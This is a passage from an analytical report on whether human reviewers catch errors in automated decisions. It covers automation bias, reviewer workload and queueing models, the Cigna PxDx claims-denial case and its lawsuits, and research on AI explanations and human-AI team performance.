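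If the same pattern held in credit and benefits, reviewers would be slower to correct an automated refusal than a colleague's, and wrong refusals are the errors that hurt applicants. But this was a single exercise in a survey, and no group of teachers marked the work without seeing a suggested mark, so it measures how much more teachers deferred to an AI than to a colleague, not how much the suggested mark itself influenced them. That influence may well have been strong whether the mark was attributed to an AI or a colleague, since teachers were more than a point off on average even with the answers already marked for them.

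Goulas and colleagues' explanation is less secure than their result. They attribute about 73% of the effect in the harsh version to teachers thinking the AI more able. Yet teachers in both versions rated the human marker as more able than the AI, and gave these ratings after choosing their own marks. The effect also looked larger among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree or were confident with technology, but the researchers urge caution about these comparisons because some intervals overlap.

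### People who resist the advice

*Algorithm aversion* means giving automated advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes then avoided it, even though it still outperformed human judgement. This aversion can do as much harm as deferring too much. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

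But people are not always averse to algorithmic advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These results may be compatible with the findings of aversion if people start out trusting an algorithm and lose trust once they see it fail.

There is good evidence that some professionals underuse automated advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but background information about the patient did. The radiologists both gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, an error called correlation neglect.

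Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) looked for a different pattern, *selective adherence*, in which people follow automated advice more often when it agrees with what they already believe. In their three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made decisions about teachers' contracts. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second also varied the teachers' apparent ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to end the contract of a low-scoring teacher if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than if the teacher was Dutch with a similar score, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

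The civil servants in the third experiment showed neither extra deference to the algorithm nor selective adherence, so the study's evidence of selective adherence comes only from the public. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

Like Goulas and colleagues, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared two sources of advice and had no group that received no advice. Their finding of no automation bias means that people deferred to the algorithm no more than to an expert. People may still have deferred too much to both. Romeo and Conti list two other studies, by Selten and colleagues (2023) and by Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), that found confirmation bias but no evidence of automation bias.

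Selective adherence would be easy to miss in an organisation's statistics. Suppose reviewers correct 30% of wrong refusals for one group of applicants and 10% for another of the same size. An organisation that tracked only the overall rate would see 20%, and not the threefold difference between the groups.

### When people adjust the wrong things

A reviewer who changes the software's results is not deferring blindly, but the changes may still be bad. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova summarise their 2021 experiment on this in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs. They asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to use short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from human participants. The two estimates for each profile were almost identical, and the students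 knew that both sources were equally accurate on average, with a typical error of 15 to 20 percentiles.

When the students had to accept the estimate without changing it, 66% chose the algorithm over the human source. When they could adjust the result, that share rose by seven percentage points and they felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They adjusted the algorithm's estimates less often than the human ones, and the predictions that followed the algorithm's advice were slightly but not significantly less accurate.

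More worryingly for human review, the students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did, they tended to change them less. This was true of both sources. A reviewer who behaved like this would mostly override results that were nearly right. The students had little to go on besides a short profile, so a badly wrong estimate may not have looked wrong to them. A lender's reviewers might do better if they could look up payslips or phone the applicant.

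### Which conditions predict deference?

A system's good track record is one of the clearest predictors of how strongly people defer to its advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Each improvement to a scoring system therefore leaves fewer errors to catch but makes reviewers less likely to catch them. Romeo and Conti report that people also trust a system too much when it is hard to verify that it is working properly.

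Parasuraman and Manzey found more automation bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's analysis. By that reasoning, a screen that shows "decline" should produce more deference than one that lists an applicant's debts and income. People are also more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion from software if they see it before forming their own view. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that time pressure makes the suggestion more influential.

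Expertise in the task usually reduces deference but doesn't eliminate it. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds, those with better diagnostic skills and training in wound care agreed less often with false AI recommendations. Greater knowledge of AI doesn't seem to reduce deference as consistently. In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn on 9,000 adults in nine countries, people who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with extensive knowledge came closest to relying on it appropriately. An introductory course for reviewers could therefore increase overreliance, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not test a course.

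Evidence is mixed on whether accountability reduces automation bias. *Computer Says No* (2021), drawing on work by Skitka and colleagues, argues that people who feel accountable examine their decisions more thoroughly and so show less automation bias. But in a personnel-selection experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, stressing people's responsibility did not significantly increase checking, while telling them that the AI might make errors did. A general sense of accountability may matter less than knowing that the AI can be wrong.

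### Do laboratory results carry over to daily work?

Professional status alone gives little protection against deferring too much to automated advice. Digital Health Insights reports an experiment by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors judged a treatment for patients whom an AI had sorted by their supposed sensitivity to it. The doctors did not recognise from the patients' results when the treatment was completely ineffective, and they did no better than lay people had in an earlier study. Experience can even be a disadvantage. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

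Relevant training may help more. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify targets, and let them revise their first answers with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' trust was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. West Point teaches cadets about AI and high-stakes decisions, but they also differ from the public in other ways, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

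People may defer to automated advice more or less in daily work than in experiments. An experimenter has to include enough wrong advice to measure its effect, so participants may see an error every few minutes. A loan officer with a good scoring system may see hundreds of correct recommendations between errors, and the research on track records suggests that he would defer more than participants do. But he may also know of local problems that no participant could, such as a card company that never reports credit limits, and if he has seen the software fail badly, he may distrust it afterward. The direction of many laboratory findings probably carries over to daily work, but the percentages do not, so a bank could not use the radiologists' error rates to predict its own.

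Employees also have reasons to defer that short experiments don't capture. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. They also describe American physicians who fear that if they prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system, they will be flagged as overprescribers and could even lose their licences. These people defer to protect themselves rather than because they trust the software too much, so neither case is automation bias. A loan officer whose overrides all go into an exceptions report is in a similar position. He might see the blank field in the file, doubt the score and still confirm the refusal.

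## How much checking does a caseload leave time for?

A reviewer who is willing to open the bureau's file also needs time to read it. A team can check every case properly only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases in a period, L is the reviewer time a proper check takes and C is the reviewer time available. This condition comes from *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper about patent offices, courts and journals that receive growing numbers of AI-written submissions. Naito calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis. The multiplication is hard to dispute, but L is uncertain because somebody has to decide what a proper check includes.

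### Ten reviewers and 10,000 refusals

Suppose the bank receives 40,000 applications a month, and 10,000 of them score below the threshold of 620. It sends all 10,000 to a team of ten reviewers, who each have 120 hours a month left for files after meetings, training and leave. Together they have 72,000 minutes, or 7.2 minutes per refusal.

A proper check means reading the bureau's file, comparing it with the application form, and contacting the applicant if something is missing. If that takes 30 minutes on average, the team can check 2,400 files a month, about a quarter of the refusals. Checking all of them would take 5,000 hours a month, or 42 reviewers' work. If one of the 42 were away for a month, the others could check 9,840 files, leaving 160 unchecked.

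With ten reviewers, the manager can order either full checks of 2,400 randomly chosen files or quick checks of all 10,000. Suppose 5% of the refusals are wrong by the bank's own rule, like the one caused by the missing credit limit. Suppose also that a full check finds 60% of these errors and a quick check finds 15%.

| Plan | Reviewers | Files checked | Errors in those files | Errors found | Wrong refusals left |
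| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full checks of a random sample | 10 | 2,400 | 120 | 72 | 428 |
| Quick checks of every refusal | 10 | 10,000 | 500 | 75 | 425 |
| Full checks of every refusal | 42 | 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 200 |

The two plans for ten reviewers catch almost the same number of errors because a quick check finds a quarter as many errors per file as a full check and takes about a quarter of the time. But if quick checks found 10% of errors instead of 15%, they would catch 50, against 72 for the full checks. The bank would have to measure the share of errors each kind of check finds to know which plan was better. Under the original assumptions, about 85% of the wrong refusals would stand with either plan.

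The table also leaves out the errors that reviewers create. Quick checks cover 9,500 correct refusals. If reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of those, they create 95 errors while correcting 75, and the review fails the net-correction standard. At the same rate, full checks of the sample would create about 23 errors and correct 72. Hurried reviewers probably make more such mistakes than careful ones, which would widen the gap between quick and full checks.

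A random sample is a poor use of 1,200 hours if the bank can tell even roughly which files are more likely to contain errors. Full checks of 2,400 files with twice the usual error rate would find 144 errors, twice as many as full checks of a random sample of the same size.

### What changes the workload

Moving the threshold changes the number of refusals, and so the time available to review each one. Suppose there are about 100 applicants at each score near 620. Raising the threshold from 620 to 640 adds 2,000 refusals and cuts the time per file from 7.2 minutes to 6. Lowering it to 600 removes 2,000 refusals and increases the time per file to 9 minutes. A decision to lend more cautiously can therefore unintentionally make the review more superficial.

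The same limit applies to a bank that reviews only applicants within a band of scores. A band from 600 to 640 would contain 4,000 applicants, and the bank would need 17 reviewers to check them all fully. Ten reviewers could cover a band of only 24 points.

The number of applications may also grow. Naito proves that if the total review load grows by a fixed percentage each year while staff capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, whatever the initial spare capacity. If the load grows by 30% a year and staffing is otherwise constant, doubling the staff once delays that point by only 2.6 years. For the bank's ten reviewers, three years of growth at that rate would cut the time per file from 7.2 minutes to 3.3.

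Naito limits the argument to fields where anyone can submit, so output can grow faster than the staff who check it. That probably describes an employer with an online application form better than an agency that pays a benefit to a small, stable group. Growth can also be sudden, as in December 2025, when the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

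The time a file takes also depends on what the reviewer decides. Naito distinguishes between judging a submission and responding to it, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection. In the bank, confirming a refusal takes one click, but an override needs a written justification and an entry in the exceptions report. If that paperwork takes 20 minutes, each override takes the time of almost three other files. A reviewer with a monthly target therefore has a reason to confirm even after spotting a problem.

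### Haste and rare errors

Having less time also makes people worse at checking. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who can get fewer hours per application after a promotion. After such promotions they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average. The loss of time is a plausible cause, since promoted examiners have more experience and should otherwise do better, although a promotion may change other parts of the job too. The examiners became more lenient, but a hurried loan reviewer would probably err in the other direction, because confirming a recommended refusal is the quickest option. Time pressure had a similar effect on the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions*.

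Errors are also harder to find when there are few of them. The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists have studied it mainly in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Naito expects a similar effect when people review the output of accurate software, with reviewers checking less and missing a disproportionate share of the remaining errors.

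In the example, each reviewer handles 1,000 refusals a month. If 5% are wrong, he reviews two or three wrong refusals on a typical working day, though he may not recognise them. If better software reduces the error rate to 1%, he reviews one every two days. If he still detected 15% of them, he would find one or two a month, but the prevalence effect suggests that he would find fewer.

The detection rates in the table therefore depend on the workload as well as the reviewer's skill. A bank that tested its staff on a batch where a fifth of the files were wrong would probably overestimate how many errors they catch on an ordinary day. The strength of this effect in loan files is less certain, because a reviewer who opens the file can see a blank credit limit more easily than a knife in a crowded suitcase.

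### Skipping checks as the queue grows

Reviewers can glance at each file and read only those that look doubtful. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model this choice with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. They conclude that a rational reviewer will check fewer files as the queue becomes more congested.

In their model, the reviewer glances at the software's output and estimates the probability π that it is wrong. Missing an error causes a loss of K. If he reviews the case for r hours, the probability that an error remains falls to πe^(−κr), where κ measures how good he is at finding errors. Each hour of review adds a loss of θ because the other cases in the queue have to wait. He chooses r to minimise the total expected loss, πKe^(−κr) + θr.

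The first moments of review reduce the expected loss at a rate of κπK per hour. Starting a review is worthwhile only if this rate exceeds θ, which means π must exceed θ/(κK). Below this level, the reviewer lets the output through unread. Above it, the best review time is (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ), which increases with the risk, but more and more slowly.

The value of θ depends on how busy the team is, since an extra minute on one file causes more delay when the queue is long. Longer reviews also lengthen the queue, so Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the value of θ that is consistent with the queue it produces. They compare two workloads with the same arrival rate, the second of which has a larger share of risky cases. The lowest risk worth checking rises from 10.6% in the first to 32.9% in the second. By their formula, a case with a 20% risk of error gets about 19 minutes of review in the first workload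 and none in the second. A case with a 50% risk gets 46 minutes in the first and 13 in the second.

The team in this illustration is far from overwhelmed. It is busy 50% of the time with the first workload and 62% with the second. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the numbers to show the mechanism and have no field data, so the size of the shift means little for any real office, though its direction is more credible. The shift doesn't depend on psychological bias, so training reviewers to distrust the software would not remove it.

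The result depends heavily on who bears the loss from a missed error. K can include harm to the customer, but a bank that never hears from the people it wrongly refuses may behave as though K were close to zero. Halving K while θ stays the same doubles the risk needed to trigger a check, and if θ is larger than κK, the reviewer checks nothing. The model also assumes that reviewers can get some idea of the risk at a glance, which they can't do from a screen that shows only a score and a threshold.

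Missed errors can also add to the queue. In another of their illustrations, people working by hand take an average of an hour per case. With AI, the review takes half an hour, but 15% of cases come back later and need an average of more than two hours of correction. The mean time per case falls to 51 minutes, but cases wait longer unless the team would have been busy more than about 76% of the time working by hand. This is because waiting times depend on how much case lengths vary as well as on their average, and a few very long cases hold up everything behind them.

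In that illustration, the organisation's own staff spend time dealing with the errors it missed. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that if the errors affect customers instead, the automated process looks cheaper than it is. An applicant who is wrongly refused and does not challenge the decision creates no further work for the bank.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a claims review system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Software picks out claims that do not match Cigna's list of accepted tests and procedures for each diagnosis, and a doctor employed by the company, called a medical director, signs the denials. According to Cigna documents that the reporters saw, its doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

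At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. The average reflects doctors signing claims in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said 50 took ten seconds. Former employees told reporters that the doctors did not see patients' records. Without the records, the doctors had nothing to check the result against, so a few more seconds per claim would have made little difference.

The capacity condition gives a separate check on these figures. An internal spreadsheet credited one medical director with 121,000 PxDx cases in January and February 2022, and former Cigna doctors said these counts were denials. If she worked 320 hours in those two months and did nothing else, she had less than ten seconds per claim. So even if the average of 1.2 seconds is wrong, she could not have properly read that many files.

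Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It declined to give further details. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays and do not deny anyone care. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that PxDx denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". He defended this by saying that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

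Cost explains why Cigna did not hire more reviewers. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which passes through a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the claims were for only a few hundred dollars, so before PxDx Cigna had found it cheaper to pay them without review, which favoured patients. With PxDx, Cigna could deny a claim without a doctor spending any time on it.

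In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denied claim. An ordinary review of each denial would have cost more than that, so the plan would save money only if the doctors did almost no checking.

Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so few errors would come back to it as work. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. His case shows that the system could be wrong, but ProPublica did not report an error rate, so we can't tell how many of the 300,000 denials a proper review would have reversed.

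Time targets can also affect doctors who do open the files. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who spent nearly 15 years at the company. She caught mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, including wrong names, body parts and diseases. In one case, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on cases, and Day says her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster. The mistakes she caught were made by people, not software, but she found them through the kind of checking that speed targets discourage.

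### What the lawsuits have established

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" in its motion to dismiss and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on that motion in March 2025, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because doctors used the system. The court rejected a reading of the plan that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It let the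 patients proceed with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties as the plans' administrator.

Cigna won on other points. The court dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. It also found that PxDx had not been used to review the claims of three of the six patients. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three patients had no such letters, and the patients offered no evidence to the contrary.

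A court generally assumes at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna, in its *Answer to Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint*, filed in May 2025, denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied that its decisions on the patients' claims had broken the federal law on employee benefit plans.

Two of the original patients remained in the case by August 2026, when lawyers for both sides signed a *Joint Stipulation* to extend the deadlines. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides were sharing witness interviews with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. On 30 October 2026, the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the timetable the lawyers proposed in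 August, arguments over that request would continue until March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027, and the trial may be the first time a court examines how long the doctors spent on each claim.

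## Does more information help reviewers catch errors?

Extra time helps a reviewer only if he has something to check the score against. He may lack five kinds of information.

| What he lacks | In the loan example | What it would help him find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inputs | The bureau's file, with its blank credit limit | Wrong or missing facts |
| The reasons for the score | That high card use lowered the applicant's score | Which fact to check first |
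| The error rate for similar cases | How often the score is wrong when a limit is missing | Cases where he should trust the score less |
| Facts outside the data | A stay in hospital that explains missed payments | Unusual cases that the model misjudges |
| Later outcomes | Whether people with similar files repaid | Whether his past decisions were right |

The bank could supply the inputs and the reasons from its own systems, but not every organisation does. Dutch officials who reviewed childcare-benefit claims got risk scores without reasons. The reviewer usually has to get facts outside the data from the applicant. These become his *private information*, meaning relevant facts that he knows and the score does not reflect. Later outcomes are the hardest to get, because for many cases they never exist.

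### Why refusals teach reviewers so little

Suppose the reviewer checks 100 loan applications that the system recommends refusing. He refuses 80 and grants the other 20, and five of those 20 borrowers default. The bank knows that 15 of his overrides were right and five were wrong, but it doesn't learn whether the 80 people he refused would have repaid, even if 50 of them would have. Outcomes are *one-sided* when we can observe the result of only one of the possible decisions.

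The reviewer therefore gets misleading feedback. The only mistakes he hears about are loans he granted against the score, because he never finds out when a refusal was wrong. If he learns from experience, he will probably learn to confirm the score. The 20 borrowers also can't represent the 80, because he picked them for looking safer.

It is also hard for the bank to tell a reviewer how often the score is wrong in similar cases, because it can measure errors only among people it lent to. If it refuses nearly everyone with a short credit history, any error rate it shows for these applicants, who most need a careful review, would be a guess based on few results.

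Employers are in much the same position, since they see only the work of the people they hire. But when entitlement to a benefit depends on a fact such as last year's income, a document can prove that a refusal was wrong.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

The best field evidence that well-informed reviewers can correct a faulty score comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that displays a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chances that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal is 18 or higher, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

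Some of the software's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation when the score should have been higher, and about 30% otherwise.

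They were worse at correcting scores that were too high. When the software wrongly marked an investigation as mandatory, they still ordered one 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all calls it marked this way. Some of the wrongly marked calls may have deserved an investigation anyway, since the county investigated about 45% of all calls in the study. A study of Maryland courts that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found the opposite pattern, with judges discounting mistakenly harsh sentencing recommendations but tending to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent crimes. Reviewers may mainly correct errors that conflict with what they were already inclined to do. If so, a loan officer who worries about defaults would be slow to correct a wrong refusal.

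The investigations suggest that the screeners' corrections were sound. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county later provided services in more than half of the cases with understated scores and in 15% of the others. But this evidence is one-sided too, because nobody visited the families whose calls the screeners had closed.

The screeners could correct a wrong score without realising it was wrong, because they had heard the call and could look up the accurate records in the county's data system. Their own judgement therefore followed the real risk even when the score did not. They also took some account of the software. Among calls whose recalculated score made an investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the software was introduced.

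The study covered one office, and most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones. The screeners had also learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The software showed neither its inputs nor its reasons. The researchers think showing them might have exposed the fault, but might also have led screeners to trust the summary and stop reading the records.

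### Did admissions officers pass on arbitrary scores?

Scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to the applicant. Two equally accurate models may score the same person differently because their training data comes from different years. This arbitrary difference will affect the decision if the reviewer relies heavily on the score rather than on the rest of the file.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this with 19,545 applications at a selective American university. They trained one model on a single year of past admissions and another on two years. The models were about equally accurate but gave 73% of the applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw.

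Among applicants with two different scores, the university admitted 4.4% when officers saw the better score and 4.0% when they saw the worse one. The estimated effect of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and it did not grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened. The officers seem to have kept most of the arbitrary variation in scores from affecting their decisions. But the experiment can't rule out an effect of up to about one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter when only 4% are admitted.

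It is less clear whether the officers made good use of the score. They also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to focus, with no cut-off. They may have ignored it, which would have protected them from faulty scores but also meant they gained nothing from good ones. Or they may have used it but discounted modest differences. Lee and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish the two. Admission rates did rise with the displayed score, but a model built to predict admissions would produce that pattern even if nobody looked at its output.

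The result may not apply at a bank where the screen shows "decline" and reviewers must justify overrides in writing. Lee and colleagues expect that people could be more sensitive to scores closely tied to the decision.

Reviewers who have both information and discretion do not always make fairer decisions. Lee and colleagues cite research by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues in Allegheny County, where screeners narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. They also cite Alex Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override the recommended default and impose harsher conditions when the defendant was Black.

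### Information that people see but don't use

A reviewer may also have the right evidence on screen and use it poorly. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a way to measure this. They consider an ideal decision-maker who sees only a reviewer's answers and makes the best decisions she can from them. If she makes better decisions when she also sees one feature of each case, then the reviewer had not fully used the information in that feature.

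Suppose a bank knows whether the reviewer confirmed or overrode each automated decision, and then checks which files have a blank credit limit. If a third of the confirmed refusals with a blank were wrong, compared with 3% of the others, the blank helps identify errors the reviewer missed, so the reviewer can't have been making full use of it. The bank could make this comparison for errors of fact, but not easily for mistaken predictions.

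Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people judged whether videos were genuine or faked by software. Participants gave a first answer, saw a computer model's prediction, and could then change their answer. Of the seven features the researchers examined, a flickering face had the most unused value for unaided participants and the least for the model. Seeing the model's prediction reduced the flicker's unused value, but people still used the flicker much less than the model did.

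The ideal decision-maker is a demanding benchmark, because she knows exactly how often a flickering face goes with a fake, and the participants did not. Still, predictions alone evidently did little to teach people what to look for. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations might direct people's attention to the features they neglect.

### Do explanations help?

One common type of explanation is a list of *feature weights*, which show how much each input raised or lowered the score. They are easy to produce for a credit score that adds up points. The refused applicant's list could show that high card use lowered her score, but not that the figure for card use was wrong, because the software has no record of her true limit. When the input is text, the software can highlight the words that most influenced its answer.

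A *confidence display* shows the software's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. It adds little to a score that already predicts the risk of default. The software also calculates this estimate without checking its inputs, so if it has the wrong credit limit, it will base the estimate on that limit.

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would have improved their results. In an experiment on loan defaults, for example, people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, closing about two-thirds of the gap between the two.

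Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not help significantly more than a simple confidence display. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

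Explanations written by a large language model may have the same drawback. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when they saw its explanations, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and accuracy barely changed. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

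*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations can make people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. In harder mazes, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Explanations helped more when they were easier to understand, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when accuracy earned them more money.

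Vasconcelos and colleagues think the difference depends on how much effort checking takes. Reading an explanation of a logic question takes about as much work as answering it, so people either do the task themselves or trust the AI. In a hard maze, checking the explanation takes much less work than finding the way out. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes that different tasks need different kinds of support, and recommends measuring both how confident people feel and whether they recover from the AI's errors.

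A second difference is probably whether the reviewer can use the explanation to prove the answer wrong. He can follow a route through a maze and see whether it reaches the exit, but highlighted words in a beer review rarely settle whether the verdict is right. Credit decisions involve both kinds of question. A reviewer who reads "Limit missing, highest past balance of $2,000 used instead" knows to ask the applicant for the missing limit, while "High balances relative to limits" gives him nothing to test. No explanation can show him in the same way that she would have repaid.

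An explanation of the second sort could also ease the time shortage. If it let someone check for a missing limit in five minutes, the ten reviewers with 7.2 minutes per refusal could run that check on every file. They would still miss errors that the explanation did not point to.

### What do the meta-analyses find?

In their meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

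On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone.

| People with AI, compared with | All experiments | AI better alone | People better alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | +0.46 |
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.74 | +0.40 |
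| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.53 | +2.20 |

Comparing the human-AI combination with AI alone comes closest to the net-correction standard. The average effect was 0.30, but this is uncertain because the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62. Adding a person to the AI made the results clearly worse when the AI alone outperformed people alone, and much better when people alone outperformed the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

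The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI led to losses in decision tasks (g = −0.27), while the average effect for creating content was positive (g = 0.19) but not significantly different from zero. Reviewing a loan or a benefit claim is a decision task. Explanations made no significant difference, with an average effect of −0.25 in experiments with them and −0.21 in those without. Experiments with a confidence display averaged −0.12 and those without averaged −0.29, but that difference wasn't significant either.

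These averages should not settle whether a bank needs reviewers, because results varied greatly between experiments and Vaccaro and colleagues did not test whether it mattered if participants knew something the AI did not. The child-welfare screeners had such knowledge, and having it is the main reason to expect a reviewer to improve on an accurate score.

Newer AI does not seem to have changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed the comparison). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the analysis offers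 little evidence about conventional credit scores.

In this analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The finding is exploratory, and it doesn't mean that explanations helped people catch errors. Suppose software is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a reviewer accepts 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. He makes 76 correct decisions and catches four of the software's ten errors. If explanations lead him to accept 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, he makes 83 correct decisions but catches only two errors.

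## What has human review done in benefits decisions?

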